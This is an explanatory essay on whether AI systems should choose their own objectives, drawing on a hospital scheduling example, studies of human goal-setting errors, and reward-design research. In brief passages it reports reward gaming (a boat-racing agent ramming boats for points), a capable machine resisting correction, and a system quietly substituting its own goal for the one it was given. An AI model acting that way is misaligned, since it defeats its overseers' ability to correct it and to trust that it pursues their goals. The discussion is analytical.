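# Should AI Systems Set Goals? Human Error, Bad Intent and the Reliability of Machine-Chosen Objectives

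## What it means to let a machine set the goal

Setting a goal means deciding what to achieve, not how to achieve it. In artificial intelligence (AI), a person has usually stated the objective and the machine has worked out the steps. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the "standard model" of the field in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He points out that control engineers, statisticians and economists work in much the same way, choosing a quantity to maximize or minimize and leaving the rest to a procedure.

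People often set goals badly. They leave out things they care about, and some deliberately set goals that harm others. AI systems have become good at finding the steps to reach a goal, which raises the question of whether they might also choose the goals, and choose better ones. The answer depends heavily on which goals are meant and what "choosing" involves.

Suppose a hospital is installing software to schedule its operations. The hospital is the software's principal, the person or body on whose behalf a machine acts. In this invented example, an operating theatre runs eight hours a day, a cataract operation takes half an hour and a hip replacement takes two hours, so a day in theatre can treat sixteen cataract patients or four hip patients. Software with the goal of treating as many people as possible will book cataract operations as long as any remain on the list, while the hip patients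 wait, perhaps in more pain. Software with the goal of shortening the longest wait will produce a different list, and so will software with the goal of relieving the most pain per hour of surgery. Each list could be a flawless schedule for its goal, so somebody still has to decide which goal the hospital should have.

### Four levels of goal

The hospital faces choices of goal at four levels, from the trivial to the very large.

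1. An intermediate goal inside a task, which the software pursues because it serves a further goal. Before drafting next week's theatre list, the software sets out to establish which intensive-care beds will be free.
2. The proxy that defines success, which is a measurable target used in place of what people really want. "Patients treated per week" is a proxy, and so is "average days from referral to surgery". In a system that learns by trial and error, the proxy takes the form of a reward function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour and so defines what training teaches it to achieve.
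3. The task itself. The hospital could point the same software at surgical waits, at missed appointments or at keeping beds free for emergencies.
4. Ultimate goals, which people pursue for their own sake. The hospital might exist to produce as much health as it can, or to help the sickest first even when that produces less health in total.

Philosophers have long distinguished intermediate goals from ultimate ones, calling them "instrumental" and "terminal". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) adds a distinction between whatever sets a goal and whatever achieves it. A thermostat keeps an office at 20°C, but a person chose that temperature. The paper's example of a delivery company is harder to classify. The company sets each driver's route, and the driver sets goals about driving it on schedule and dropping off the right parcels. To head office, the driver's decisions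 look like ways of carrying out the company's plan, but to the driver they are goals. Whether a machine "sets goals" therefore depends on the level being considered.

Experts mean different things when they talk about an AI's goals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 specialists. One participant attributed harm to human values imprinted into a model and denied that AI has goals of its own. Another described a system that had been given a goal by a person, wrote its own checklist for reaching it, and was pursuing a subtask from that list. "That's still an AI goal," the participant insisted. The two views may be compatible, because the second concerns an intermediate goal and the first concerns where a system's deeper aims come from.

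Machines already choose many intermediate goals, and people still make most of the larger choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The 70% is a loose measure of goal-setting, because Anthropic counted "which approach to take" as planning, along with what to do and what counts as done. An AI model classified the decisions, and the study excluded sessions that ran without a person taking part.

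Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) compares Claude's progress to an engineer's career. A junior engineer is told that the export button is broken and fixes it. A more experienced one is given a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic reports that Claude can now find its own method for solving a loosely specified problem, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose. Even deciding what to build next quarter is a choice about tasks, because it assumes the company already has a purpose.

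Later figures are consistent with this. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, where "leads" means that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found none of its measured work at the next level, which requires a system to identify the problem itself and carry the work through to deployment with no human involved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise reports that people set the company's research priorities. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output using a taxonomy from the research organisation Epoch AI, which has a separate category for deciding what to work on, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text. That fraction may understate the agents' role in planning, since a decision to drop a project can take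 one sentence.

### Proposing, choosing, revising and inferring

"Setting" a goal can also mean different things, which give the machine different amounts of power. Proposing a goal gives it the least. The hospital's software might analyse the waiting list and suggest that managers target the longest wait instead of the average. The managers can refuse, but the software still has some influence over the outcome if they consider only its suggestions.

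Choosing goes further, because the software selects the target and starts booking patients to meet it. The hospital can still limit this by approving a list of acceptable targets beforehand, in which case the managers have made part of the choice.

Revising means changing a goal already in force. Suppose the software is set to maximise the number of patients treated, and its data show that hip patients are deteriorating. It might stop pursuing the target without replacing it, which is a veto. Or it might start booking by severity of illness, which is substitution, because the machine has replaced the goal it was given with one it chose. A veto leaves the managers with no schedule, so they know something is wrong, but they may not notice a substitution because they still have a schedule, even though nobody asked for it.

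Inferring a goal is different, because the machine estimates one that somebody already has. Russell's essay describes a formal version called the assistance game, in which a robot has to bring about outcomes that a person values, but only the person knows how valuable each outcome is. The robot starts with probabilities for what the person might want and updates them as it watches the person act. Suppose the scheduling software considers it equally likely that the managers care about the number of patients treated and that they care about treating the sickest soon. A manager then overrides the list to move one urgent hip patient ahead of four cataract patients. If a manager who cared about numbers would do that 10% of the time, and one who cared about the sickest would do it 80% of the time, the probability that the managers care about the sickest rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about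 89%. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, lists assistance games among the ways for systems to learn goals that users have under-specified. It warns that subtle errors in a stated goal can produce unacceptable results even with a single user whose preferences are fixed.

The calculation gives the software no goal of its own, but it needs starting probabilities and a model of how managers would behave under each possible goal. Where the managers' conduct fits several goals equally well, those assumptions determine which one the software infers, so the machine (or whoever built it) is in effect choosing the goal. Even a correct inference doesn't guarantee that the machine will act on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that an AI recognises what its designers really want and still follows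 the objective they gave it.

### The argument for delegation

The case for letting the machine set the goal comes down to two premises and a conclusion.

1. People set goals badly, through error or through bad intent.
2. In this situation, a machine would set a better goal than the people who would otherwise set it.
3. So, in this situation, the machine should set the goal.

Error and bad intent need separate treatment. A goal error is a gap between the goal a person states and the one they would endorse if informed and clear-headed, as when a manager who wants to relieve suffering writes "treat as many patients as possible". Bad intent means a goal that is accurately stated but harmful to others. A manager who wants to hide the longest waits from inspectors and asks the software to do so has made no error. Software that understands people better can help the mistaken manager, but it will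 also be more useful to the dishonest one unless it has some ground for refusing.

The first premise offers little support by itself, because a poor human record does not show how well a machine would do, and the machine may well have acquired its aims from the same people. The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, which compares machines with people and has to be judged separately for each kind of decision. A system could be better than a tired manager at picking a target for Tuesday's list and worse than the hospital's board at deciding whom the hospital should serve.

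Someone who finds both premises plausible still has to say what higher standard, used to rank candidate goals, makes the machine's goal better. Cataract surgery is the better goal if the standard is patients treated per hour, but hip surgery may be better if the standard is pain relieved. If the managers supply the higher standard, they have made the more important choice themselves, and the machine is working out what follows from it. If the machine supplies the standard too, its goal is better by a test it chose, and letting it choose that test needs a separate justification.

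It is also hard to know beforehand whether a machine's goal is good. A hospital can judge a weekly scheduling target by how the software's earlier suggestions turned out, but it has no comparable track record for the question of what a hospital is ultimately for, and no agreed way to score one. The people checking the machine's choice are also the same people whose judgement the first premise puts in doubt. A person who could not have written down a good goal may still recognise a bad one from its results, but by then the machine has already acted on it.

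How much that matters depends on whether anyone can undo the mistake. A poor target for one week's lists can mostly be corrected the next week, though not for a patient whose condition worsens in the meantime. If the hospital follows the target for years, closes its orthopaedic ward and lets the surgeons go, changing the target in the software will not bring them back. The machine may also resist correction. Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to defend itself against interference, which would make the goal hard to change even if people had the formal power to change it.

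Finally, the conclusion is that AI systems should set goals, but neither premise covers anyone's right to choose them. Being able to spend your salary more wisely than you do doesn't give a stranger the right to spend it. Patients, staff and taxpayers could similarly object to software choosing the hospital's target, even while admitting that its target would serve them better. People who think only results matter will deny that this is a separate objection, and much of the disagreement over delegation comes from whether they are right about that.

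### Two opposed starting positions

Russell accepts the first premise, arguing that outside the laboratory and artificial settings such as chess, people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly. But he rejects the conclusion, writing that machines, unlike humans, are "not entitled to pursue their own objectives". He proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. As Quanta Magazine explained in January 2020, this uncertainty would lead the machine to look to people for guidance.

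This uncertainty is supposed to keep the machine under control. Software that is unsure of its target can treat a manager's attempt to stop it as evidence that it has misread what people want, and so has a reason to let the manager go ahead, whereas software that is certain of its target would learn nothing from the attempt. Russell's example of a problem without a precise objective is recommending medical treatments, where patients, relatives, doctors, insurers, hospital systems and taxpayers all have preferences that nobody knows at the outset. He does not propose to write one value system into machines, and Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* presents him as regarding attempts to impart "values" and "ethics" to AI as a dangerous folly. He lists as unsolved how a machine should combine the preferences of many people, some of them malicious, and how to keep it from changing people's preferences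 to make them easier to satisfy.

Tommaso Dorigo, a particle physicist, argues in a Science 2.0 blog post of 31 July 2026 that a sufficiently smart system should be expected to reason about its objective and modify it in ways people cannot predict. He says research has concentrated on preventing this drift, and asks whether people could guide it instead. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) similarly questions whether it is logical to assume that AI systems will "remain captives of human goals" as they progress towards general intelligence.

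Dorigo's example is a boat-racing video game in which a learning system, rewarded for points, scored more by repeatedly ramming other boats than by racing to the finish. He imagines teaching the system what boats cost, how people race them and why human life matters more than either, then asking it to construct its own objective. He suspects many such agents would try to win the race with as little damage as possible. He offers no experiment, and asks readers to send him any they know of. The example also fits his starting point poorly, because the system pursued its original goal effectively and did not revise it. As Dorigo himself explains, the error was made by the people who used points as a proxy for racing well.

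In ordinary cases the two proposals would look fairly similar, since both have the machine study people to work out what they want. Dorigo notes the resemblance to earlier work on inferring goals from human choices. The proposals differ in what the machine does with the result. Russell's machine keeps treating people's reactions as evidence that it may be wrong, while Dorigo's agent builds a comprehensive objective for itself, in the hope that people would endorse it in retrospect. Misalignment is a difference between what the machine aims at and what its principal wants, and Dorigo says only that a fuller picture of the world would prevent it "to some extent". He writes that an agent that understood a little about the stock market might avoid disrupting it, while one that understood the whole economy might judge the system to be flawed and set out to destroy it.

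## How people set goals badly

In Dorigo's example, the people who rewarded the boat-racing system for points meant no harm. Goal errors like theirs arise in several ways, and some are much easier to fix than others. A reminder may be enough for a manager who has forgotten something, but it won't help one who has remembered everything and chosen a bad way to measure it.

Suppose the hospital now uses its software to plan staffing in the emergency department, and the managers ask for the shortest average wait. The software finds two workable schedules (all figures are invented). Under Schedule A, patients wait 20 minutes on average, and 6 patients a week who need immediate treatment do not get it. Under Schedule B, the average wait is 25 minutes, and 1 patient a week who needs immediate treatment does not get it. The software would choose Schedule A because its average wait is shorter, even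 though more patients miss urgent treatment.

Most managers who saw both sets of figures would want B. To put that into the goal, they have to decide how many minutes of average wait a missed case should count as. At 2 minutes each, A totals 20 + (6 × 2) = 32 and B totals 25 + (1 × 2) = 27, so B wins with the lower total. The exact number hardly matters here. If a missed case counts as *w* minutes, the schedules tie when 20 + 6*w* = 25 + *w*, or *w* = 1. B is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed urgent case is worse than one extra minute on the average wait.

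The corrected goal can still be wrong, because it counts missed cases in minutes of average waiting time. If the department sees 1,000 patients a week, 2 minutes on the average is 2,000 minutes of waiting in total. A manager who meant two minutes of one patient's time would really be counting a missed case as 0.002 minutes on the average. Schedule A would then win again, by 20.012 to 25.002.

### Leaving things out

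The managers had always cared about urgent cases but didn't mention them. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) measured how common such omissions are by asking business students what they wanted from decisions that mattered to them.

In the first study, students imagined choosing a business school and wrote down every objective relevant to the choice. They then saw a master list of 28 objectives, such as "geographic location" and "availability of electives", and ticked the ones that mattered to them. Finally, they matched the ticked items to their own list. Any ticked item without a match was an objective the student said mattered but had not thought of.

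Among the 62 students who completed the task correctly, the average number of objectives ticked was 13.6. On average, they had come up with 6.0 of these themselves and missed the other 7.6, or 56%. Of these students, 71% had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first.

These students had already chosen a school, and they may have rushed a paper exercise. The third study addressed both problems by recruiting students who were looking for a summer internship, giving them a week to think, reminding them partway through and encouraging them to consult other people. The 28 who finished still missed, on average, 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked, or 53%. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 on average and the ones they had listed 7.4.

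A list of sensible-sounding objectives may lead people to tick items they don't care about. Bond and colleagues reply that the answers were anonymous, and that people who ticked items just to look thorough would hardly have rated them as important. In the internship study they also included an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and it scored only 2.9, which suggests that the students were not rating everything highly. Some students may still have formed new preferences on reading the list, rather than recognizing objectives they already had. This matters little for someone about to give a machine a goal, since the goal would have lacked the missed objective either way.

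The same paper describes how Keeney began helping Seagate Software, a new company assembled from about a dozen acquisitions, to work out what it was trying to achieve in 1995. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and society, and sent them their lists of objectives to correct. The combined lists contained 39 specific objectives, which the managers agreed represented what the company wanted. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%. Part of that gap may reflect a division of labour, because a finance chief and an engineer can reasonably think of different things, but either of them would have left out most of the objectives if they had written the company's goal alone.

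People seem to forget some of what they care about because thinking of one objective leads them to others of the same kind. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) sorted the objectives from the earlier studies into four categories and checked which categories each student's ideas had come from. If students had been forgetting at random, they would have listed about the same share of their objectives in every category, but their ideas clustered. In the business school study, students produced 2.60 objectives in their best category, against 1.84 expected by chance, and 0.58 in their worst, against 1.36. Someone who starts with salary, for example, will tend to think of other things to do with salary, and may never consider whether they would enjoy living where the job is.

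Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that omissions lead to worse decisions. A student choosing an internship can still notice on the day that the office is unpleasant, even if "pleasant office" was not on the list. The hospital's software cannot correct for an omission unless somebody gives it the missing information. Omissions could therefore do more harm when people hand a written goal to a machine than when they make the choice themselves, although these studies did not test that.

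### Measuring something else

A person can remember everything that matters and still choose a poor measure of it. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, collected examples in his 1975 essay *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. In one, an insurance company wanted its staff to pay claims accurately, but judged them by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when a payment was too low but rarely when it was too high, so the staff learned to pay whenever they were in doubt.

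The economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about monetary policy in the same year. His version of Goodhart's law is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. For example, a short average wait may be a fair sign of a well-run emergency department as long as nobody is rewarded for it. Once staff are under pressure to shorten it, they can hire another nurse, or they can start the clock later and keep ambulances queuing outside. The second method is cheaper, but it breaks the link between the recorded wait and the quality of care.

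Proxies can also fail without anyone gaming them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such programs score roughly 200 million people a year. The program in the study predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year, on the reasoning that sicker patients need more care and so cost more.

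The researchers compared the program's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra help. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs each year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so their costs understated their need. The researchers point to barriers to care, such as transport and work commitments, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust their doctors.

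The program predicted cost well, as its developers had asked. Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs, $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used programs of this kind, including this one, but it also judged them by how well they predicted cost, so its evaluation couldn't show that cost was the wrong proxy.

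Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice of target mattered by training new models on the same data and changing only what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. The researchers call the original choice of cost "reasonable", because saving money was one of the programme's aims. Choosing cost would have been a large goal error for a health system that wanted to help the sickest patients, but no error for one that cared only about saving money.

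### Mispredicting what one will want

A goal can be complete and well measured and still disappoint the person who set it. Wanting something involves predicting how it will feel to have it, and the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have shown that such predictions go wrong. They call the result "miswanting".

In a 1998 study by Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues, assistant professors predicted how happy they would be after their university decided whether to give them tenure, a permanent post. They expected a refusal to make them much less happy for the next five years. Former assistant professors who had been through the decision reported a much smaller difference, and those who had been refused tenure were not reliably less happy than those who had received it. Gilbert and Wilson argue that people imagine the event on its own, ignoring everything else that will be going on in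 their lives, and underestimate how well they will come to terms with bad news.

Other psychologists have disputed the size of the effect. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that people asked to predict their general happiness often describe how they will feel about the event itself, which would exaggerate the gap. Gilbert and Wilson rejected that explanation. Even if the critics are right, people may set goals based on how they expect to feel about an event when what they care about is their general happiness.

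The objective-listing studies could not have detected this error, because they measured what mattered by each student's own ratings. A student might list "prestigious employer", recognise it on the master list, rate it 9 out of 9, and still be miserable working for one.

At the hospital, the same error would affect the weight given to a missed case. A manager might set it at 2 minutes while looking at a spreadsheet, then find that far too low after meeting the family of a patient whom the staff had missed. The later judgement isn't obviously better, since grief and guilt can distort a judgement as well as inform it. But if the manager would stand by the higher figure when informed and clear-headed, the original weight was a goal error, and listing the objectives more carefully would not have revealed it.

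### Tuning by trial and error

People who build learning systems often know that their first attempt at a goal will be wrong. They write a reward function, train the system, watch what it does and adjust the function until the behaviour looks right. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers who had trained driving software how they designed their reward functions. All 8 publications whose authors described the process had used some version of this method. According to the paper, there was no known research on the method's consequences.

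*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. To study the risks of this method, the researchers then gave 30 experts the deliberately simple task of training an agent to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, so it has to go back for water from time to time. The experts chose the learning algorithm, its settings and the reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

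Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward function that would lead an agent maximising it to behave very differently from how they intended. They made this mistake partly because they scored each situation by how good it seemed, whereas the algorithm adds up the rewards over time.

An invented example shows how that goes wrong. Suppose an expert gives the agent 1 point for each step when it is fed, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both hungry and thirsty. This ranking is sensible. But if the agent takes 6 steps to walk from the water to the food, eats for 10 steps before it gets thirsty, and takes 6 steps to walk back, one round trip earns (6 × 0.5) + (10 × 1) − (6 × 1) = 7 points in 22 steps, or about 0.32 points a step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking never gets thirsty and earns 0.5 points a step, so the agent scores the most points by never eating.

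A simple formula, 1 point for each step when the agent isn't hungry and nothing otherwise, would have encoded the task exactly. Practitioners often avoid formulas like this because they can be hard to learn from. An agent that wanders at random may go a long time before it eats, and until then it can't tell whether it is making progress. So designers add points for progress, such as drinking, and these can change what the best behaviour is.

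Tuning a reward function also fits it to the particular learning method. Booth and colleagues found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their reward function, so that it did worse with algorithms or settings other than the ones they had chosen. In separate computer experiments with 5,196 reward functions, changing a setting such as the weight given to distant rewards produced a ranking largely uncorrelated with the original. A designer who keeps adjusting the reward function until the agent behaves well has learned that it works with that algorithm and those settings, but not that the goal is right.

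*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a related problem. Designers tend to check a reward function against particular training scenarios, and the same function can produce bad behaviour when the system meets something new, such as unfamiliar terrain. The paper proposes that the system treat the reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in those scenarios, and be cautious outside them.

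The hospital can make this mistake when it sets the penalty for missed cases. Suppose the managers would accept 2 more minutes on the average wait to avoid one missed case, but have never put this into words and are adjusting the penalty until the software's choice looks right. They start at half a minute per missed case. Schedule A scores 23 and Schedule B scores 25.5, so the software picks A, which has the lower score but which the managers know is wrong. They raise the penalty to 1.5 minutes, which brings A to 29 and B to 26.5, and the software picks B. They stop there, although any penalty above 1 minute would have made the software choose B over A, and these are the only schedules they have tested. The next month the software finds Schedule C, with an 18-minute wait and 5 missed cases. With the penalty at 1.5 minutes, C scores 25.5 and beats B. At 2 minutes, C would have scored 28 and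 lost to B's 27.

### How much help puts right

All of this supports the premise that people set goals badly, but mostly for people working with little help. A test of whether a machine would do better should compare it with a person who has decent support. Otherwise the machine may get credit for an improvement that a checklist would have produced.

Some kinds of help reduce omissions, while others do surprisingly little. In the largest experiment in their 2010 paper, Bond and colleagues asked 295 business students to list their objectives for an internship, then gave them a second chance to list objectives in one of six versions of the task. The table shows four of these versions. Before any prompting, the students had listed an average of 6.39 objectives.

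| What the students read before their second attempt | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Please review your list for anything missing | 0.55 |
| A warning that people usually list less than half of what matters to them | 2.77 |
| The same warning, with a set of categories to think about | 3.56 |
| The same warning, with a request for at least nine more | 4.87 |

The students rated the added objectives as highly as their original ones, so they weren't just padding their lists. Politely asking students to check again had almost no effect, and four in five of those asked added no objectives. They seem to have needed convincing that their lists were incomplete.

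Examples didn't help, and may have hurt. Students who started with four sample objectives missed 10.8 of the objectives they later recognised, compared with 7.9 for students who started with a blank page. The samples were mostly about reputation and may have kept students thinking about it. Software that suggests goals could have the same effect if people see its suggestions first, but could work like the master list if they see them after making their own attempt.

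Experience made no clear difference in the same experiment. Students who had recently chosen an internship listed 6.22 objectives and those still deciding listed 6.55, a gap that could easily be chance. The practitioners who wrote faulty reward functions did so despite being experts. Neither result rules out the possibility that people get better at setting goals through long practice with quick feedback. A shift manager might get that kind of practice, but a student choosing one internship doesn't.

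Groups do better if their members think separately first. Bond and colleagues advise each person to list objectives alone, try to double the list, and only then combine it with the others' lists, because early discussion draws everyone towards the first ideas raised. Even the most thorough Seagate executive named only 23 of the 39 objectives on the combined list.

Help with omissions has limits, though. In a smaller study, 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic first listed an average of 9.6 of the 21.9 objectives they later recognised, or 44%. When they tried again with categories as prompts, that rose to about 57%. If a machine's list covered 65% (an invented figure), it would beat the unaided lists by 21 percentage points but the prompted lists by only 8.

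Review by other people has a weaker record against bad proxies. Doctors had the chance to correct the cost-based program, because it referred patients above the 55th percentile to them with information from their records. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. At the same enrolment rates, picking patients at random within each band of risk scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have made it 26.9%. The doctors were reviewing one patient at a time, and the fault only showed up when researchers compared thousands of patients against a second measure. The researchers were also human reviewers, but they had the data to question the target itself.

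Software can help designers check their reward functions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how closely a reward function matches a person's ranking of ways the system might behave. This measure could help with the food-and-water task, where an expert who saw an agent drinking for 200 steps would rank that behavior low. But the paper warns that the measure may mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe. If the hospital's managers rank schedules without thinking about urgent cases, the measure will rate "shortest average wait" as a good match for what they want.

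The best remedy for misprediction may be to ask somebody who has already lived with the result. Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues found in 2009 that women predicted their enjoyment of a speed date more accurately from another woman's report of her date with the same man than from his profile and photograph. A hospital considering a new target could ask another hospital that has used it for a year.

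How much support people should get in a fair comparison with a machine depends on the decision. Keeney's work at Seagate took hours of interviews with a dozen executives, which is reasonable for founding a company but far too much for planning next Tuesday's shifts, where the realistic alternative to the machine may be one tired manager with a checklist. When the decision is a hospital's purpose, the alternative is a board that has months to spend and can consult staff and patients and learn from other hospitals. A machine would have to choose better than the board could with all that help.

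## Where a machine's chosen goal comes from

Even with months to spend and plenty of advice, a board needs a higher standard to choose between goals, and so would a machine in its place. The philosopher Totschnig (2020) explains in *Fully Autonomous AI* that a goal has force only because it furthers some value or principle.

The standard also needs justification. If a manager says that an emergency department exists to save lives, a colleague can ask why saving lives should matter more than relieving pain, and the manager will have to appeal to a higher principle. People usually stop at a principle they find obvious or one set out in the hospital's charter. A machine also has to stop somewhere. It can use a score that people have fixed, rely on patterns it learned in training, or derive its goal from a broad principle such as "serve humanity". Human judgement influences the goal in all three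 cases, but it introduces different errors in each.

### Searching for a better proxy

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the designer's standard from the reward function that the learner tries to maximise. In their set-up, a separate formula scores the learner's whole life from the outside. They asked which reward function leads to the best life as that formula measures it. This is the optimal reward problem:

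best reward function = arg max over *r* in *R* of E[*F*(*h*)]

*R* is the set of candidate reward functions. *h* is the history of everything that happens when the learner trains on one of them, *r*, in a randomly chosen environment. *F* scores that history by the designer's standard, and E is the average score over many such histories. "Arg max" means the *r* with the highest average score.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) found that when a learner is limited in some way, it can do much better with a reward that differs from the designer's own standard, even though that standard seems the obvious choice. The paper describes a simulated bird looking for worms on a three-by-three grid, which walls divide into three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other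 two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird can see a worm only when standing on it and can't remember which corridors it has already searched.

The researchers measured worms eaten per step. Over a run of 200,000 steps, their figures come to:

| What earns the bird a reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating | About 2 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | About 1,200 |
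| Eating, and doing things it hasn't done lately | About 14,900 |

The bird that cared only about eating ate far less than the one moving at random. The first bird probably kept going back to where it had found a worm, but a new worm never appears where the bird has just eaten one. A bird that could keep track of where it had looked ate about 23,000 worms.

The best reward function had a weight of 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for variety. The variety bonus was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same spot. Before weighting, repeating an action after 2 steps earned 0.5, and repeating it after 20 steps earned 0.95. The designer didn't care about variety, but giving it nearly seven times the weight of eating got the bird thousands more worms.

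Singh and colleagues had found something similar with an earlier version of the food-and-water task that Booth and colleagues gave their experts. A computer tried 3,240 reward functions and scored each by the designer's only standard, how much the agent ate over 75,000 steps. The best function took away 0.05 points for each step when the agent was hungry and thirsty, but only 0.01 when it was hungry and not thirsty. It also gave 1 point for being fed and thirsty and half a point for being fed and not thirsty, which few people would think to write. The size of the thirst penalty mattered a great deal, because some functions rewarded relief from thirst so heavily that the agent didn't eat often enough. The search could reject these because they scored poorly on eating.

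This is the clearest sense in which a machine can find a better objective than a person would write. But the gain depends on the learner's weakness. In another of the worm experiments, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. It never needed to look more than 8 steps ahead to reach its next meal, so when it could plan that far, no other reward could improve on a reward for eating. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the same holds in general. If so, substitute rewards will help less as learners improve.

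A hospital could benefit in the same way. Suppose the managers want the lowest average wait over a year, but the software can only plan one week at a time. It may keep putting off long, awkward operations because each week looks better without them. A penalty for each of these operations still waiting on Friday could lower the year's average wait, even though clearing them by Friday isn't a goal in itself. A search over thousands of possible penalties might well find a better one than the managers would.

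The managers' standard would still be the test, along with any errors in it. If the managers forgot about staff exhaustion, the search might settle on a Friday penalty that wears out the nurses. In the case Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the developers had chosen to predict cost, so a search would have looked for better ways to predict cost. Searching removes mistakes in turning a standard into a reward, but it leaves omissions and bad measures in the standard, and it may exploit them more thoroughly.

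A substitute reward can also go wrong when nobody checks it against the standard. Designers often give an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that it explores. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the "noisy TV problem", in which the agent neglects its task to seek out a source of random events, because random events never become familiar. The bird's variety bonus was similar, but the researchers kept it because the bird ate more worms with it.

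### Goals from patterns in training

A language model can propose a goal even when nobody has given it a score to guide its search. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small model a folder of files and a long-term memory, and told it to set its own tasks. In several runs without supervision, it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter and several programs for recognising square numbers. The researchers note that these tasks are common in the training data. The model explored its folder only when the prompt encouraged it to, and if it failed to record that it had finished a task, it set itself the same one again.

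A model's choice of goal depends on the huge amount of human-written text it was trained on, any further training by its developers, and the wording of the prompt. As a result, it proposes the kind of goal that people tend to write down, and a goal's resemblance to what people usually ask for is a poor guide to whether it is worth pursuing. If most published hospital targets concern waiting times, a model will probably propose waiting times, even for a department where something else matters more.

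Different people forget different things, though, so a model trained on the writing of thousands of managers, nurses and patients may suggest objectives that any one of them would have missed, much as the combined list at Seagate contained far more objectives than any single executive's. The model would do little to correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, because the mistake appears throughout its training text.

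The experiment is weak evidence about more capable systems. The model had only about 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and it had probably never been trained to choose tasks. Nachkov and colleagues think such training could make models much better at it. Somebody would then have to decide which self-chosen tasks to reward, and so would set the standard for a good task.

### Goals from a broad principle

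People could also give the machine a principle and let it work out which goals would serve that principle. Russell's proposal that a machine should aim only to realise human preferences is one example. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a computer scientist's reply to Totschnig, sketches a more general version, in which the machine selects its goals according to a high-level aim such as serving humanity. Such a machine might make paper clips for as long as the world needs more of them, then switch to making something else.

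A machine given a principle combines it with its beliefs about the world to produce a set of goals that can change with circumstances. This could avoid some omissions, because a manager who writes "help the sickest patients first" doesn't have to list every illness. But the machine then has to interpret the principle. Suppose a hospital has one free bed and two patients. One is in constant severe pain but in no danger, while the other feels fine but has a 5% chance of dying this month without treatment. Either could count as the sicker patient, so the machine needs a measure of sickness to choose between them. The managers may all have approved the principle without noticing that they disagree about these two patients.

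The machine's interpretation of its goal may also shift as it learns. Totschnig, drawing on the philosopher Steve Petersen, asks whether an object still counts as a paper clip once a machine has used up all the paper, and all the people who might clip it, to make such objects. More precise wording may not prevent such shifts, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that can turn out to be false. For example, nobody today would know how to carry out an order about phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning materials released.

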